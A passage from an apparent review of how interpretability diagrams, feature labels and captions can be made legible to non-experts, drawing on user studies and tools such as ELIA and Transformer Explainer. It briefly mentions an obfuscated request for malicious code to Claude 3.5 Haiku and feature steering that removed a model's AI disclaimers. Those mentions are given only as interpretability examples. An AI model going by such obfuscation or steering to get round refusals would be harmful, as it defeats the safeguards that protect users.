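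Researchers need these marks because it's easy to lose one's place in a graph of several hundred nodes, and someone who has just pinned a node knows what its black outline means. But people also share graphs, and the file format described in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* stores the pinned nodes, the supernodes and the last node clicked. A newcomer who opens a shared graph can therefore see outlines that record someone else's choices. They might naturally guess that the outlined nodes are the important ones, which is partly right, since people pin what they find important. A newcomer who has learned from N2G that an outline marks the start of a path would misread them.

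For a public version, I would use the border for only one purpose. A coloured halo outside the node could mark selection, with a caption such as "chosen by the person who made this diagram", and the border could then show a fact about the network. Giving each section its own legend is a weaker fix, because readers have to remember which pane they are in.

### The trouble with error nodes

Error nodes are the hardest role to explain and probably the worst one to leave out. Lindsey and colleagues cannot interpret these nodes but keep them to show how incomplete an explanation is.

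The gaps can be large. In the "DAG" graph, one feature that promotes "DA" gets its third-strongest input from an error node (0.071, compared with 0.098 from the strongest), but the small diagram leaves that node out. In another case, someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious code in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that error nodes in many graphs are too common for the important circuits to be followed.

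The name "error node" is itself a problem because it suggests that the language model made a mistake, when it may have answered well. The error belongs to the auxiliary model, and a better auxiliary model makes it smaller. Ameisen and colleagues measured this with the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with their preferred auxiliary model and 0.37 with a simpler type. The share from error nodes therefore rose from 39% to 63%, although the language model was the same.

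The diamond doesn't help newcomers either. It marks a decision in flowcharts and a branching point in business process diagrams, so an office worker could reasonably conclude that the model was choosing between options at that node.

For non-experts, a single grey box labelled "not explained by this method" would be better than dozens of diamonds. The box could have an arrow to the output and show a percentage, which is easy to get from the replacement score. But a single box doesn't show where the gap is, which sometimes matters more than its size. In the scrambled request, the unexplained part falls on the words that made the request dangerous, so a diagram of it should put the grey box there.

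## How can labels and captions carry technical meaning in plain words?

In the Dallas diagram, a person labelled one box "Texas" after looking at texts that activate the features in it. In newer tools, a language model chooses the labels. The model itself contains no such label, but the word makes the box look like a part of the model that stores knowledge about Texas. Newcomers will probably trust a familiar word more readily than a colour or an outline, so a badly chosen word can mislead them more.

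### From example texts to a label

Most labels start as short descriptions written by a language model called the explainer. Software first runs the network on a large collection of text and saves passages on which a feature is highly active. The explainer reads these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and writes the description. The same model or another one is then given the description and some other passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The more often its predictions are right, the higher the description scores.

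In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five passages and a list of the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The descriptions for the Dallas prompt included "Texas (state)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)".

All three labels fit their features, but a newcomer would need help with two. The "say capital city" feature is active on words such as "in" and "the" before a place name, and it makes the names of capitals more likely to come next. "Say" is researchers' shorthand for that effect, and "makes a capital city more likely" would be clearer. The "capital (economics)" feature is active on passages about loans and financial markets. A reader may wonder what finance has to do with Dallas. The feature is presumably active only because the prompt contains the word "capital".

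### How descriptions go wrong

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the nearly right description "belt". The description did well on tests with real passages because the passages that activated the feature contained the word. It did badly when a language model used it to write new sentences, because a sentence about an ordinary belt doesn't activate the feature much.

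That second test gives a clarity score:

*clarity* = | 2*p* − 1 |

where *p* is the share of comparisons in which a sentence written from the description activates the feature more than a random passage does. If the "belt" sentences win 60% of the comparisons, the clarity is 0.2. If they win every time, it is 1. This test is probably closer to how newcomers use a label, because they too have to imagine examples from the words alone.

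Other descriptions fail because the feature is messy. Puri and colleagues found a feature that reacts strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates failures of the feature from failures of the explainer, which may miss a shared word ending or topic. Its tool, built for researchers, compares descriptions from three explainers and uses agreement as a sign of reliability. It also shows test scores, because the explainers may share a bias. If the explainers disagree and the passages have nothing obvious in common, "no clear meaning found" is a better label for the public than the most appealing of the three guesses.

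Some labels make a feature sound more sophisticated than it is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that responds to technical and geometric vocabulary. The feature is highly active on text such as "subtract 5 from both sides", and also on a sentence about a sculpture, a large "cube" on a wide "rectangle". The label "technical and geometric vocabulary" would fit both passages, while "reasoning" would seem to fit only the first.

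A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active but mislead people about what the feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model normally gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the researchers strengthened the feature moderately, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest setting the disclaimers disappeared, although the label could lead readers to expect more of them. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, which weakens the example, but a similar feature in Google's Gemma model gave a cleaner result.

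*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions are most faithful when they combine what activates a feature with how the feature affects the output. A tooltip could give these as two short lines, one starting "responds to" and the other "makes more likely".

Boggust and colleagues tested how people use feature descriptions written in ordinary English or in the structured notation, though their 24 participants were AI experts. Each participant read a description, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers ran the phrases through the model and compared how strongly the near miss and the best of the three activated the feature. On 9 of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the notation as with English.

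Extra words in the English versions caused some of the mistakes. One feature responds to "expected to", but its description added that the phrase often indicates a prediction about the future. A participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. Another description mentioned hours in the "p.m." format, which one participant took to mean any time in the evening.

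Descriptions could also be too short. The label "days of the week" in the notation led many participants to write just "Monday", which hardly activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences. Non-experts may well make the same mistakes, but printing one real example phrase beside each label would probably prevent most of them.

### What a three-word label leaves out

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels that experts wrote for 722 features in two models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". On average, a reader who knew a feature's label would still have to choose among the equivalent of about seven features. These labels come from a project on subject-verb agreement, where plural nouns are bound to be common, so other collections may have less repetition.

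Features can reasonably share a label, and a diagram for newcomers would often merge them into one box. A shared label becomes a problem when two boxes have the same name but different functions. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" features are active mainly in scientific text, while others predict words such as "are" and "were".

The labels averaged three words, so qualifications went into a separate notes field. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had hedges such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". A diagram that prints only the labels omits all these hedges, although including one can take only one more word, as in "mostly plural nouns".

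### Naming groups automatically

Grouping features into supernodes and naming them by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini instead, which costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. The model first reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups. It then assigns the remaining features to groups, 50 at a time, and finally merges, renames or drops groups.

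The instructions specify everyday words and names of no more than five words, which should help newcomers. But the instructions for describing each feature forbid hedging, which rules out the "mostly" that experts often wanted in McCann's data. GPT-5 mini is also given the prompt and the most likely answers when it names the groups. This could bias it towards names that make a neat story, although the instructions are to take names only from the feature descriptions.

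Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one. In 97 of them, it produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". In two others it missed features that were present, and in the last the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the model appears to use them.

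A second test used 15 graphs that people had grouped. A language model read a summary of each group and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It chose correctly 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 93.4% for the automatic ones. The comparison may favour the automatic method, because the nine wrong options came from features left out of every group. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, compared with 208 for the full automatic method, so they probably left out many relevant features that made convincing wrong options.

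A high score can mean little, as the results for arithmetic show. Earlier research found that language models add numbers by two routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the total. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and got names such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens". Only 12 of the 1,885 names described any arithmetic mechanism. Yet the groups scored 87% on the same ten-option test on a sample of these graphs, because a group can be coherent without explaining anything.

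*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures which prompt tokens activate each neuron and which outputs the neuron makes more or less likely. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models describe what activates each group and which outputs it promotes. Another model then predicts the measurements from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual measurements.

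For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while the language models' descriptions averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The language models had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts.

Switching a group off is a more direct check of its name. When Arora and colleagues switched off "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, as expected from the name. The naming is more worrying for a group from their study of harmful medical advice, which appears as "urgent medication reminders" in a table and "medical pronouns" in the text. Switching it off stopped the harmful advice completely, and the researchers think it deals with following instructions in general, which neither name conveys.

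Probe prompting names features by fixed rules. In the revised version described in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a language model writes four or five sentences related to the original prompt, and software records the word on which each feature is most active. In the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. In the other sentences it peaks on several small words, most strongly on "the" just before "capital", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

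To test the names, Birardi and Paulo weakened the groups for one US state and strengthened those for another. The model's answer switched to the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, but for only 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers. The method did much worse on questions about painters, at 18.9%. These rates are somewhat generous because the researchers chose the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair, though they did the same for the random features. Automatic groups for Texas worked about as well as human ones. The automatic groups switched the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, and the human groups did so for 38.

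This swap is the most demanding of the tests, because changing misnamed features shouldn't produce the right capital. But none of the three projects asked lay readers what the names meant. Their scores reflect agreement with activations, measured effects or groups made by people. A name such as "(containing) related", from probe prompting, can pass a swap test and still mean nothing to a lay reader.

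### Can a caption check its own claims?

Eidt and Feldhus's tool ELIA writes whole paragraphs about a graph, not just labels. On its circuit page, a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, receives a picture of the graph and a written summary of the most important feature activity. The model writes an explanation and then lists the factual claims in it.

Software checks claims about numbers and connections against the stored data. The same model fact-checks broader claims for plausibility. Users can see the verdict and the evidence for each claim.

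The system verified 45 of 46 claims about whole circuits, 132 of 137 about smaller parts of circuits and 120 of 125 about individual features. That is 96% overall, compared with 87% for captions on one of ELIA's heatmaps. (One sentence in the paper calls the circuit scores "uniformly perfect", which doesn't match these figures.)

The paper's appendix shows why some of these verdicts deserve little trust. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the caption mentioned a "country names" feature in layer 31, and the checker properly verified this by finding the feature there. The caption also called the late layers a "decision-making hub". The checker accepted this because late layers are generally supposed to combine information into an output, but that reason would apply to any prompt. In another verdict, the checker cited a stock sentence about late layers as if it were a measurement.

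The worst example is a claim that high activation suggests the model is confident in its answer. The checker accepted it on the same general principle, but activation doesn't measure confidence. The answer's probability is a much better guide, and a caption could print it because the software already has it. For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" had a probability of 30% in Birardi and Paulo's model and 96.5% in Arora and colleagues'.

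ELIA's results don't separate claims that the software compared with data from claims that only sounded plausible, so the 96% figure is hard to interpret. A designer could find checks that don't use the data by shuffling the layer numbers and running the checker again. If it still accepts a sentence about late layers, it isn't comparing that sentence with the graph. The caption should leave out such sentences, even if they are true of most models. The checker also can't detect what a caption omits, such as a large unexplained part of the circuit.

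### Rewriting one legend entry

In N2G's neuron graphs, a bold outline marks a node connected to a termination node in the stored data. That definition is short but almost useless to a newcomer, which makes the outline a good test of plain wording.

A designer can test a rewritten entry for accuracy by reading it literally, using it to predict when the neuron fires, and comparing the prediction with what N2G found. The table shows this test for six versions, using the invented "except" and "river" examples from earlier sections.

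| Legend entry | Phrase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Node connected to a termination node" | "everyone except" | Correct, but the drawing has no termination nodes to look for |
| "End of a path" | "everyone except" | Wrong for a reader, who comes to "everyone" first |
| "Important word" | "everyone except" | Misleading, because "except" matters at least as much and has a plain outline |
| "The neuron fires on this word" | "everyone except" | Wrong, because the neuron fires on "except" |
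| "Start here" | "everyone except" | Correct, but doesn't say what starts or where to stop |
| "First word of a phrase that makes the neuron fire" | "river shore" | Misleading, because "river" can start "river bank" but not "river shore" |

A better version is "A phrase that this neuron responds to can start here. Follow the arrows to a red word. A red word with a bold outline can be enough by itself to make the neuron respond."

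This works for "everyone except" and for "excluding", which needs no context. It also works if "except" is sometimes enough on its own and has arrows leading into it. The word "can" makes the first sentence true of "river", but a reader could still follow the wrong arrow to "shore". If the designer keeps the two "river" nodes merged, the entry also needs a warning such as "not every route works".

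The new entry is 29 words long, almost five times the length of the original. If a graph has no red words with bold outlines, the designer can drop the last sentence, which is 12 words long. If some nodes contain fragments such as "idae", the designer should replace "word" with "word or part of a word".

### Legends, tooltips, glossaries and limits

Anything a reader needs to avoid a mistake belongs in the legend, which is always visible. Tooltips are better for details about a single node. Students who tried ELIA often relied on the person running the session to explain things, and they suggested adding tooltips and summaries. Even DECODE, which is for experts, has tooltips for technical terms and a short guide with examples beside its buttons.

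For the "everyone" node, a tooltip might read "Example: 'everyone here except'. The neuron responds at the word 'except'." This gives a real phrase and corrects the likely assumption that the neuron fires on "everyone".

Adding a number to a tooltip takes more care. N2G applies its threshold of one half twice, first to the shortened passage and then to the substitutes, so a substitute can stay in the graph with only a quarter of the original activation (½ × ½). A tooltip saying that the neuron responds at least half as strongly as it did in the original passage could therefore be wrong. "Responds clearly" would be vague, and showing the measured percentage for each phrase would be safer.

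A glossary suits terms that appear in many places, such as "neuron" and "feature", but only if its definitions use words the reader already knows. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen define a "Class-1 feature" through a "Phase-3 ranking" and three "pools", which is fine for researchers who are about to read the methods. For newcomers, "neuron" could be defined as "one small unit of the model, which produces a number for each word it reads". The legend, tooltips and caption should all use the same term, because a newcomer may think "neuron", "unit" and "node" are three different things.

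Captions should state a result's limits beside it, in plain words. Foote and colleagues say that their graphs only partly capture neurons in later layers, but most people can't tell from an F1 score of 0.37 how often a graph is wrong. For an average graph in layer 5, the designer could write: "When this graph predicts a response, it is right about 4 times in 10. It misses about 3 in 10 real responses." A caption for one of ELIA's circuits might read: "This diagram covers one answer to one question. The model gave that answer a probability of 30%."

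## Can non-experts read a circuit graph?

A newcomer to a circuit graph has to make sense of the nodes and arrows before thinking about neurons or features. Many people can't explain how to read even an ordinary network diagram, such as a map of friendships, though a short lesson may be enough for simple tasks. Only one published study seems to have tested people from outside the research field on a circuit graph, and all 18 of them were studying computer science.

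### What museum visitors made of network diagrams

For *Data Visualization Literacy of Youth and Adult Science Museum Visitors*, Börner, Maltese and colleagues interviewed 273 visitors to three American science museums. Of these, 146 were adults and 127 were in a youth group made up of children aged 8 to 12 and their parents or guardians. The researchers printed 20 charts, maps and network diagrams on cards, without their labels or legends. Each visitor looked at five cards and said whether each type of display was familiar, how they would read it and what they would call it.

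Adults found the displays unfamiliar 31% of the time, and the youth group 45%. Visitors' names for one network diagram included "connection chart", "spider web diagram" and "scribbles". People can read a diagram without knowing its technical name, and the visitor who suggested "connection chart" had clearly grasped the idea. But Shu, Pister and colleagues (2024), in *Does This Have a Particular Meaning?*, cite the study as evidence that most visitors struggled to explain how to interpret the network diagrams.

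When the visitors described how they would read the displays, colour made up 16% of the things they mentioned, size and quantity 13%, and lines less than 5%. Fewer than 1% of answers described reading as a series of steps. This is more worrying for neuron graphs, because readers have to follow them in order, and most people apparently don't expect to read a picture that way.

Many visitors also said they would use the title, legend or key, although the cards had none. The study therefore probably underestimates how well people read a properly labelled diagram. It also suggests that they will look for a legend if there is one.

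Börner (2014) reported a similar result from 900 visitors to six museums, a very high proportion of whom could not interpret displays beyond "very basic reference systems". Network diagrams pose a problem here because they usually have no axes. Rotating one doesn't change its meaning, and two layout programs can draw the same network so differently that it looks like two networks.

### A short lesson may be enough for simple tasks

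*Network Visualization Literacy* (Zoss, 2018), a dissertation that Börner supervised, reports more hopeful results. Zoss recruited 709 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and about 60 people from Indiana University with training in network science. Everyone first practiced on a network of eight nodes and 14 links, and saw the correct answer or an explanation after each question. Then, on networks of 30 to 379 nodes, they estimated quantities such as the number of nodes, links or clusters, and clicked on the node with the most links or on nodes that bridged two clusters.

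Training in network science did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the final models. Zoss concludes that a brief lesson seems to bring novices to about the level of trained readers. She adds that 60 trained people may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that some tasks may be hard for everyone. Because participants had a practice round, the study can't show what novices could do without help. The tasks were also quite unlike reading a neuron graph, since the nodes had no labels and nobody had to follow arrows.

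Replacing technical terms with everyday words helped novices on only two of seven tasks. The group asked about "people" and "friendship connections" instead of nodes and links was more accurate than the control group on those two, less accurate on one, and about the same on four.

Before the experiment, Zoss asked 51 network researchers which properties a person could estimate from a diagram. They were especially pessimistic about the average number of links per node, which had the lowest typical error of all the numerical tasks in the experiment. People who draw circuit graphs may also misjudge what newcomers will find difficult.

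### What beginners notice and what they miss

Shu and colleagues asked four people to mark anything meaningful or confusing in several network displays that had a written explanation of the encoding beside them. Three were master's students in design and computer science, and one was a social scientist. The participants mostly marked thick links, nodes with many connections and dense clusters, and only one pointed out a node that joined two groups. Newcomers may therefore also miss an unmarked bottleneck in a neuron graph, such as the "core" token "out".

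One of the four also asked whether the empty space between nodes meant they were less relevant to each other. Novices often look for meaning in distance, according to the 2018 book chapter *Network Visualization Literacy*, a review by Zoss, Maltese and colleagues. In experiments by Sara Fabrikant and colleagues, people judged how similar two nodes were mainly by the length of the lines joining them, and paid little attention to the number of links along the route. Wide lines could override this habit, and dark lines could to a lesser extent.

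In an attribution graph, a short arrow may only mean that two features are in neighbouring layers, but these results suggest newcomers will take it for a strong connection. Making stronger arrows thicker, as ELIA does, should help correct this mistake. Arrows in a neuron graph have no strength, so they should all have the same width and, where possible, the same length.

Beginners can also get stuck because they don't know what to look for. AlKadi, Serrano and colleagues ran workshops and observed a six-week course for people analysing networks (*Understanding Barriers to Network Exploration with Visualization*, 2022). These analysts struggled mainly before they used a particular tool, when they were defining their goals, choosing which structures mattered and deciding how to draw them. Someone reading a finished circuit graph doesn't have to make all those decisions, but still needs a goal.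 Printing a question above the graph, such as "Which words must come before 'except' to make this neuron respond?", would supply one.

### What 18 students did with ELIA

All 18 students in Eidt and Feldhus's study of ELIA used all three of the tool's pages (a within-subjects design). One page has a heatmap of how much each input token influenced the output, another has a three-dimensional plot that places the prompt among different types of task, and the third has the circuit graph. All three pages have automatic captions.

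The students took about an hour. They rated each page for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and answered three multiple-choice questions about it, nine in total.

| Experience with language models | Mean score | Average wrong answers out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Expert | 1.00 | 0 |

The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23).

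Students rated the circuit page and the task-type page significantly higher than the heatmap page (*p* = 0.006). That *p*-value is only a rough guide, because the test assumes that different people rated each page. The heatmap's median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study.

Students were less positive about the circuit graph in the interviews. Displays that showed too much at once often overwhelmed them, and the researchers give the main circuit graph as the example. Students consistently praised the Subnetwork Explorer as "very clear". This view is on the same page and shows only the paths into and out of a feature the reader chooses. It may therefore account for much of the circuit page's good ratings. Students often asked the facilitator for help, and they also suggested that the tool should adapt its complexity to the user.

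### Did the captions close the knowledge gap?

Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the captions helped to bridge the gap between novices and more experienced users. But every student had captions on every page, so the study can't show whether novices would have done worse without them. The facilitator's explanations may have helped just as much, or the questions may have been easy.

Novices got less than half a question wrong on average, so even a perfect score put the experts only 0.05 ahead. A harder test might have separated the groups.

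The lack of a significant correlation is also only weak evidence that experience made no difference. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual 5% level. By a standard approximation, the observed value of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience could have had no effect or quite a strong one.

The reported scores also combine all three pages, so they don't show how well students understood the circuit graph itself. Even the novices were new only to language models, and probably not to diagrams of nodes and arrows. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025) links difficulty in reading charts to weak statistical knowledge, gaps in schooling and socioeconomic differences. A sample of undergraduates will largely miss the people these factors affect.

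The high scores are still mildly encouraging, because they show that computing students can answer basic questions about a model's internal workings when they have captions and someone to ask. The researchers could find out what the captions contribute by hiding them from half the students and asking harder questions.

No other test from 2025 or 2026 seems to show whether non-experts can read a circuit graph. Boggust and colleagues tested AI experts, who read descriptions of features, not graphs. In November 2026, Lincroft and colleagues wrote that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability results comes from other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words. The closest earlier attempt to reach non-experts that they found was the Patchscopes Explorable, an interactive article with fixed examples.

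### How many nodes should come first?

The best evidence on size comes from ordinary network diagrams. In an experiment by Mohammad Ghoniem and colleagues, which Zoss and colleagues review, people did worse on every task when a diagram grew from 20 nodes to 50, and worse again at 100. The experiment included no diagrams with fewer than 20 nodes, so it doesn't show that a 20-node diagram is comfortable to read.

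In Zoss's main experiment with novices, however, the number of nodes didn't consistently predict errors, and people did well on many tasks even with a network of 321 nodes. But her participants were mostly estimating totals or finding prominent nodes. Following a path is different because every extra branch is another chance to make a mistake.

In 2002, Colin Ware and colleagues asked people to find the shortest path between two nodes in a graph. The number of links in the path slowed people down most, followed by sharp changes of direction, lines crossing the path and branches leading off it. A neuron graph with 15 nodes and many crossings could therefore be harder to follow than one with 25 nodes in tidy rows.

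A reasonable first view for newcomers is a single path, or at most about ten nodes, with no crossing edges. Twenty nodes would be a sensible upper limit for the first few views. Both numbers are judgements, since nobody has tested them on circuit graphs.

Automatic pruning is unlikely to get an attribution graph down to this size. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, even the strictest setting left 27 nodes, so the first view has to group nodes into boxes or show only part of the circuit.

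### Building up or cutting down

Many designers follow Ben Shneiderman's advice to show an overview first, then let people zoom and filter, and give details on demand. Zoss suggests this approach for interactive network diagrams. It makes sense for an analyst who needs to find something in unfamiliar data, but it would start newcomers on the view that overwhelmed ELIA's students.

Museum research gives some support for the opposite order. *Meaning making through data representation* (Wojton, 2014) compared visitors who built up a graphic one layer at a time with visitors who took a complete one apart. Those who built it up were more likely to base each interpretation on the last. Those who started with the complete version couldn't forget what they had already seen, and generally had nothing new to say about the simpler versions. Börner also reports that building up complex displays led to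 more accurate interpretations than taking them apart. Both accounts probably come from the same project, so they shouldn't count as independent results, and neither involved neural networks.

The Dallas diagram could build up like this:

| Step | What appears | Boxes on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dallas → Texas → say Austin → Austin | 4 |
| 2 | capital → say a capital → say Austin | 6 |
| 3 | The shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" | 6 |
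| 4 | A grey box for what the method can't explain | 7 |

Some people may stop at step 1 and conclude that the model reached "Austin" only by way of Texas. Labeling that step "route 1 of 3" would show them that there are other routes. The boxes should also stay in the same places from one step to the next, because if the software recalculates the layout each time, the reader has to start again with what looks like a new diagram.

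A neuron graph could start with "everyone → except" and then add the other words that can replace "everyone". Red nodes with bold outlines should come later because they need an extra sentence in the legend. That way, readers learn each mark with an example in front of them.

### When to reveal more

Explanations seem to work better when they describe the part of the display someone is looking at. Shu and colleagues tested this with 20 people who knew little or nothing about adjacency matrices, tables in which a filled cell stands for a link. Half studied printed sheets of typical patterns, while the other half used Pattern Explainer, a tool that lets people select any area of a display and explains the patterns in it. Both groups trained for 15 minutes, and the researchers then asked them to find patterns in three new matrices without the sheets or the tool.

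People who had trained with the tool correctly identified an average of 21.8 patterns, compared with 9.7 for those who had used the sheets. The difference is large for such a small study, and it lasted at least a few minutes after the tool was gone. Some of the benefit may have come from the tool's ability to list every pattern in a display. The study also used matrices, which look nothing like circuit graphs. Still, the result supports explaining a new node when the reader selects it, rather than putting everything in one long legend.

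Readers may misjudge when they are ready for more. Two people in the printed-sheet group felt confident after training but found only seven and eight of the roughly 45 patterns, because they had misunderstood some of them. A quick question before the next step, such as "Would this neuron respond to 'except' on its own?", would catch such mistakes. The answer should appear immediately, as it did in Zoss's practice round.

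Participants in an earlier part of Shu and colleagues' research disagreed about how much guidance they wanted. One complained that the tool had no clear, progressive learning path, while another preferred the printed sheets because they let people learn at their own pace. "Next" and "Back" buttons would suit both. *NetworkNarratives* (2023) similarly offers tours that explain a network slide by slide, but the feedback on it came from eight experts in network analysis, so its value for newcomers is unknown.

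Some readers will want to skip the steps, and a button such as "Show all 55 nodes" would let them. Other readers could also see from the label how much the simple version leaves out.

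## Does hands-on experiment help non-experts understand a model?

People who try out a language model in a guided tool can learn more about it than people who read a blog post or watch a video, but it is less clear whether the experimenting is what helps. Cho and colleagues found such an advantage for Transformer Explainer, in which people type a sentence and watch a small model predict the next token. Lincroft and colleagues compared it with another hands-on tool, PatchLens, and could not tell which taught more. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested interactive lessons on four AI topics, including language models. Scores on language models fell in every group, including people who had no lesson.

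None of these studies tested a circuit graph, but they show how beginners cope with coloured diagrams of a model's internals. In one study, readers could not interpret a colour cue.

### How Transformer Explainer draws a model

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 small in the user's browser. More than 563,000 people had used it before its conference presentation in April 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*.

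The main view is a flow diagram based on Sankey diagrams, which use band width to show how much of something, such as energy, flows from one place to another. Coloured bands show the sentence passing from left to right through the model, and a band's width shows how many numbers the model holds for each token at that point.

Colour shows what each part does. In attention, the model compares one token's "query" with the "keys" of that token and earlier ones to determine how much information to take from each. Queries are blue, keys are red, and the scores from comparing them are purple, a good choice because many readers know that blue and red make purple. Cho and colleagues also made the next part of the model, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), blue to suggest continuity, but a beginner could reasonably conclude that the MLP is related to queries. The study did not test the colours separately.

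GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention units called heads, so a complete drawing would be crowded. The tool shows one block and one head at a time. It draws the other heads like cards in a stack and fades the bands at the edges to suggest more blocks. Minor operations appear as dots with explanatory tooltips.

To see more detail, the user clicks a part marked with a magnifying glass. The part expands where it is while its surroundings fade, so the user can still see where it belongs. For example, the last part of the diagram expands to show how the model's raw scores become probabilities. If token *i* has a raw score of *z*ᵢ and the user sets the "temperature" to *T*, its probability is

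*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 88%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 62%. The user moves a slider and watches the probabilities change, without having to read the formula.

Of 145 people who tried both a blog post and an early version of the tool without a built-in guide, 74% preferred the tool, but some did not know what to look at first. Cho and colleagues then added 20 short cards that follow a sentence through the model. Each card highlights the relevant part of the diagram in yellow, and a pointing finger shows where to click. Users can also click on something they don't understand to open the card about it.

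### Did people learn more than from a blog post or video?

Cho and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to the tool, a blog post or a video series, with 30 in each group. The blog post and videos were popular explanations of the same kind of model, and the researchers removed unrelated material so that each resource took about 30 minutes. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory.

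People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, significantly more than either the blog group or the video group (*p* = 0.021 for each comparison). The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the *p*-values to 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 limit. The paper reports no standard effect size, such as a difference in standard deviations, so the evidence is clearer that the tool helped than how much it helped.

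Tool users had the largest advantage on topics where they could change something and see the result. They beat the blog group on how a model chooses the next token (*p* = 0.011) and the video group on the model's overall structure (*p* = 0.026). On attention they did better than both groups, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.056). They did comparatively poorly on the MLP, the only topic without interactive features of its own.

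Cho and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the interaction itself helped. It may have, but the MLP may also be harder to understand. With two comparisons on each of seven questions, one low *p*-value could easily arise by chance.

Participants seemed to value guidance as much as experiment. In written comments, 26 of the 30 tool users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features, but when they rated features individually, they put the guided cards first, followed by the flow diagram and the option to enter their own text. Every tool user had all three features, so the study can't show which one raised the scores. Testing a version with the same diagram and cards but no controls would show what experimenting adds.

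The researchers also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants because they failed simple questions about the material, rushed the quiz or spent too little time studying. These checks are sensible, but if one format led more people to give up, comparing only those who persisted would make that format look more effective than it was.

*TransforLearn* (2023), an older interactive tutorial on models that translate text, offers some support for the main result. Lincroft and colleagues describe an evaluation in which its users answered most conceptual questions more accurately than readers of a blog tutorial.

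### Words in place of numbers

Transformer Explainer shows the parts that every prediction passes through. PatchLens shows how one particular prediction develops, using two techniques from interpretability research.

The first is the logit lens. A language model normally turns its internal state into a prediction only after the last layer. The logit lens does this after every layer, giving the words closest to each intermediate state. PatchLens shows these words in a grid with one row for each token and one column for each layer. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" third.

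The second technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses the information in a cell. The learner drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's, and the model runs again with the copied state in place of the original. Dragging the "Tower" cell into "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Replacing this state was enough to change the answer for that pair of prompts, but this doesn't show that the model stores the information only there.

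Lincroft and colleagues began with a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens by running code and reading heatmaps. Few knew heatmaps well, and several asked to see the tokens directly. They also struggled to relate the heatmaps' rows and columns to the model.

Nine of the ten students who finished the exercise found signs of interesting behaviour. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to generalize from this. Others wanted to change the model's state as well as look at it, which is why PatchLens includes patching.

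The researchers drew up five design goals from the workshop and earlier studies. The table shows the ones that matter most for visual encoding, each with a possible equivalent in a neuron graph.

| Goal | In PatchLens | In a neuron graph |
|---|---|---|
| Readable tokens in place of numbers | Each cell contains a word, and shading shows its probability | Nodes already contain words, but the marks around them need explaining |
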